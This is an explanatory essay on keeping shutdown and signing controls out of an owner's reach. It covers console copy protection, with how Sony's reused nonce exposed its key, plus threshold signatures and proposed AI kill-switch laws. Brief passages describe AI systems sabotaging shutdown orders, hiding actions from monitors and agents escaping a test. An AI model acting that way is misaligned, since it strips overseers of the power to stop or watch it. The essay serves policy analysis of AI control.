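Console makers sell their hardware to people who may try to defeat its controls. A console is supposed to run only software that its maker has signed, because otherwise owners could play pirated games. The maker keeps the signing key, but the signature check runs on a machine in the owner's possession.

| Console | On sale | Main defeat | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | A secret key crossed an unprotected connection between two chips |
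| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Sony reused a number that should have been random |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | A flaw in permanent start-up code |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Precisely timed voltage changes disrupted start-up |

Sony's mistake gave away the outsider's key itself. Each signature in Sony's scheme uses the private key d, a fresh secret number k, and a hash h of the software. The published signature consists of r, which depends only on k, and

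s = (h + r·d) / k

where the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number. Sony used the same k every time. Anyone with two signatures could therefore subtract one from the other to find k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and then calculate d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r. With d, owners could sign their own software, and the console had no way of distinguishing it from Sony's.

The Xbox One's protections lasted more than 12 years. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in a 2019 talk that its designers had treated the owner as an attacker from the beginning and trusted nothing outside the main chip. They aimed to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or $600, rather than to make it impossible. Microsoft also let owners run home-made programs in an official developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console.

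An exploit published in 2024 reached the kernel of the Xbox One virtual machine that runs apps, but not the layers beneath it. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen took control of the original 2013 model by disturbing its voltage at two exact moments during start-up. The flaw is in the chip, so Microsoft can't fix it with an update. The break hardly mattered commercially by then, because the console's successor had been on sale since 2020.

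### What separated the successes from the failures

All four consoles depended on a key that the owner did not have, and three of them were broken within about four years. Keeping the key from the owner is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An owner who can't get the key can attack the check instead, and a check that runs on the owner's machine eventually has to withstand everything the owner can do to it.

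The locks on the trains didn't depend on a key held outside the train, and they lasted only until experts examined them. Activation Lock works well because Apple's servers decide whether to unlock a phone, and because a phone unlocked without them tends to lose much of its value. Console makers have a similar second defence. They can ban an altered console from their online services, and the owner can't reverse the ban by tampering with the console.

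How hard someone will work to defeat a control also depends on what they stand to gain. Chen's target of $600 made sense because a pirate saves only the price of some games. The owner of a data centre full of AI chips might gain far more, which is why Petrie designed chip licences with a billion-dollar attacker in mind. Twelve years is an impressive record for a games console, but it is weak evidence of how long a similar design would last against a government laboratory.

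### Dividing the authority

If an outsider holds the key, the owner may try to bribe, threaten or deceive that outsider instead of attacking the hardware. Organisations have long reduced this risk by dividing authority between people. Under the US military's two-person rule, for example, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon.

Software often imitates the two-person rule by requiring two approvals for a dangerous action, but anyone with root on the server that counts the approvals can change the count. Splitting the job between administrators with separate machines and accounts helps. Cryptography can go further by dividing a key among several people so that it can't be used unless the required number of them take part.

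Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the basic method in 1979. To divide a secret number so that any two of three people can recover it, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Give each person one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. A single point fits lines that cross the axis anywhere, so it reveals nothing. (Real systems use very large numbers that wrap round at a prime, since small whole numbers would narrow the possibilities.)

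Bringing the points together would recreate the whole key on one machine, where an administrator could copy it. With a threshold signature, the full key never exists in one place. Each holder uses their share to produce a partial signature, and any two partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature.

Suppose the purchasing agent's company has promised its insurer that outsiders can stop the agent. The company owns the payment gateway and could replace it, so the company's bank checks for a current lease instead and refuses any payment without one. The finance manager, the insurer and an outside auditor each hold a share of the signing key, and renewing the lease requires two of the three shares.

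Suppose a corrupt employee of the auditor controls the auditor's share. The employee can't renew a lease alone, because the bank rejects a partial signature, and can't stop the agent by refusing to sign, because the finance manager and the insurer can renew without the auditor. The employee can leak the share, after which a thief needs only one more. The worst case is a deal with the company. Because the company already controls the finance manager's share, it needs only one corrupt outsider to keep the agent running against the insurer's wishes. The company would have to give up its share to remove that risk.

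The number of signatures required also determines who can stop the agent. With two of three, the insurer can't do so alone, because two holders have to withhold their signatures. Requiring all three would give every holder a veto, but also let one lost key halt the payments. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming corrupt, and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing their share, all independently, the choices compare as follows:

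| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that corrupt holders can renew by themselves | Chance that lost shares stop all renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Two of three | 0.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Three of three | 0.01 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

A single key with one holder would have a 5 per cent chance of each failure, so requiring two of three shares makes both less likely. If one holder loses a share, payments continue, but both remaining holders must sign every renewal, and the chance that another loss stops payments rises to almost 10 per cent a year. The two can create three new shares of the same key, so the bank doesn't have to change anything. They should do this quickly and delete their old shares, in case the missing one was stolen.

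### Law as the outside authority

The law can stop an owner even without a technical control on the machine. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic had full control of its computers and could have left the models running. It obeyed because a government can reach a company's staff, contracts and bank accounts, whereas a criminal gang with a downloaded model has far less to lose.

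The episode also shows how blunt an improvised order can be. Congressman Ted Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". In July 2026, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a specific power.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

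The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, to make rules within 90 days. Companies covered by the rules would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
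- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario".

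Once the Secretary decided that such an incident had occurred, the government could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

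Officials would check compliance after the company's confirmation, through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill requires no other audit. Officials could investigate at other times, but nobody would have to test a switch before it was needed in an emergency. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year, which is more than some companies' entire revenue, but a bigger company could afford it for a while. Officials could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, which a company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

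The bill doesn't specify whom the switch must resist. A company could meet its wording with a program like the purchasing agent's watchdog, which any administrator could disable. The definition of a covered incident might help a little, because it doesn't limit sabotage of a shutdown instruction to sabotage by the AI, so an employee's interference could count. That would make the interference reportable, and perhaps grounds for an order, but it wouldn't make interfering any harder. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting systems down. These could cover administrators, but companies wouldn't have to follow them.

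The bill is also narrow, applying only to companies that offer others systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. The company with the purchasing agent would fall far outside its scope, as would most people who run a downloaded model.

Even the incident that prompted the bill might not count as a covered incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill addresses the problems this incident caused. A lawyer might argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing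 "in a controlled environment", but the text does not settle the question.

### California's order and recommendations

California has come closer to requiring regular outside tests. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by November 16. One subject was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

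Newsom published the recommendations on November 18, two days after the agencies' deadline for submitting them. Under the main shutdown proposals, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

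That treats the owner as a possible opponent, at least in law, as do the report's proposals on auditors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists licences that the state could revoke and a suggestion that officials, not AI companies, should choose who evaluates a model. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told a state senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut down large systems.

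A demonstration by the company's cooperative staff would have the same limits as any other drill. The order doesn't specify whom the "kill switch" should withstand, so verifiers would need to decide whether that includes a hostile administrator.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". No verifiers exist yet either, and Newsom's order gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations to apply for the role.

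### The EU's stop button

The European Union's AI Act already requires shutdown controls for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

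The duty protects the overseer's ability to stop the machine. It does not give outsiders a way to stop it, nor does it deal with an owner who chooses not to. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by "unauthorised third parties", but that term would not normally include the owner's administrators.

The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

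| Measure | Who could order a stop | Who would test the switch | Must it resist the company's administrators? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal officials, after an emergency order | No | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | The state, in an emergency | Independent organisations | Not specified | Proposals, with no bill yet |
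| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's human overseers | The system's provider, or in some cases an approved outside body | No | In law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The arguments over compulsory switches

The supporters' simplest argument is that nothing currently guarantees that the largest developers can stop their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says that the federal bill "closes that gap". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a working shutdown switch would also be good for business, because customers would trust AI with riskier work. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, although such a poll can't show whether voters would accept the downsides of using it.

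Opponents of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, said such duties were impossible to meet. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), much of Silicon Valley criticised the bill's "technically infeasible requirements". The critics included OpenAI and Hugging Face, the companies on either side of the July 2026 breach. The objection is correct about copies that other people have downloaded, because no developer can recall them. It is much less convincing for a model on the developer's own servers, and the final version of SB 1047 applied its shutdown duty only to models the developer controlled.

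In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill specifies who would trigger it but is much looser about when. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition covers any pursuit of an unintended goal, risky or not. AI agents often misunderstand their instructions, so the definition, read literally, could cover a model that booked the wrong flight. The main restraint on the government would then be its duty to respond proportionately.

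That breadth matters because a government can also be the wrong party to control a shutdown switch, as Nvidia argues about chips. A company that received a mistaken or political order would have to obey it while appealing, and hospitals or utilities that relied on the model might lose access during the appeal. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but no second official has to approve an order. Requiring two of the three to agree would make a wrongful shutdown less likely, but it would also delay a justified one.

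Other critics think a switch comes too late. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, argues in CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026) that the state should also regulate delegated authority, meaning what an AI system may do without asking anyone. This applies the principle of least privilege to regulation. Such rules complement a shutdown duty and would help in more cases.

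The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January. Congress might also limit what California can do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. The revised version would let states keep stricter laws, according to a summary that one of its sponsors released on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the revised text had not appeared.
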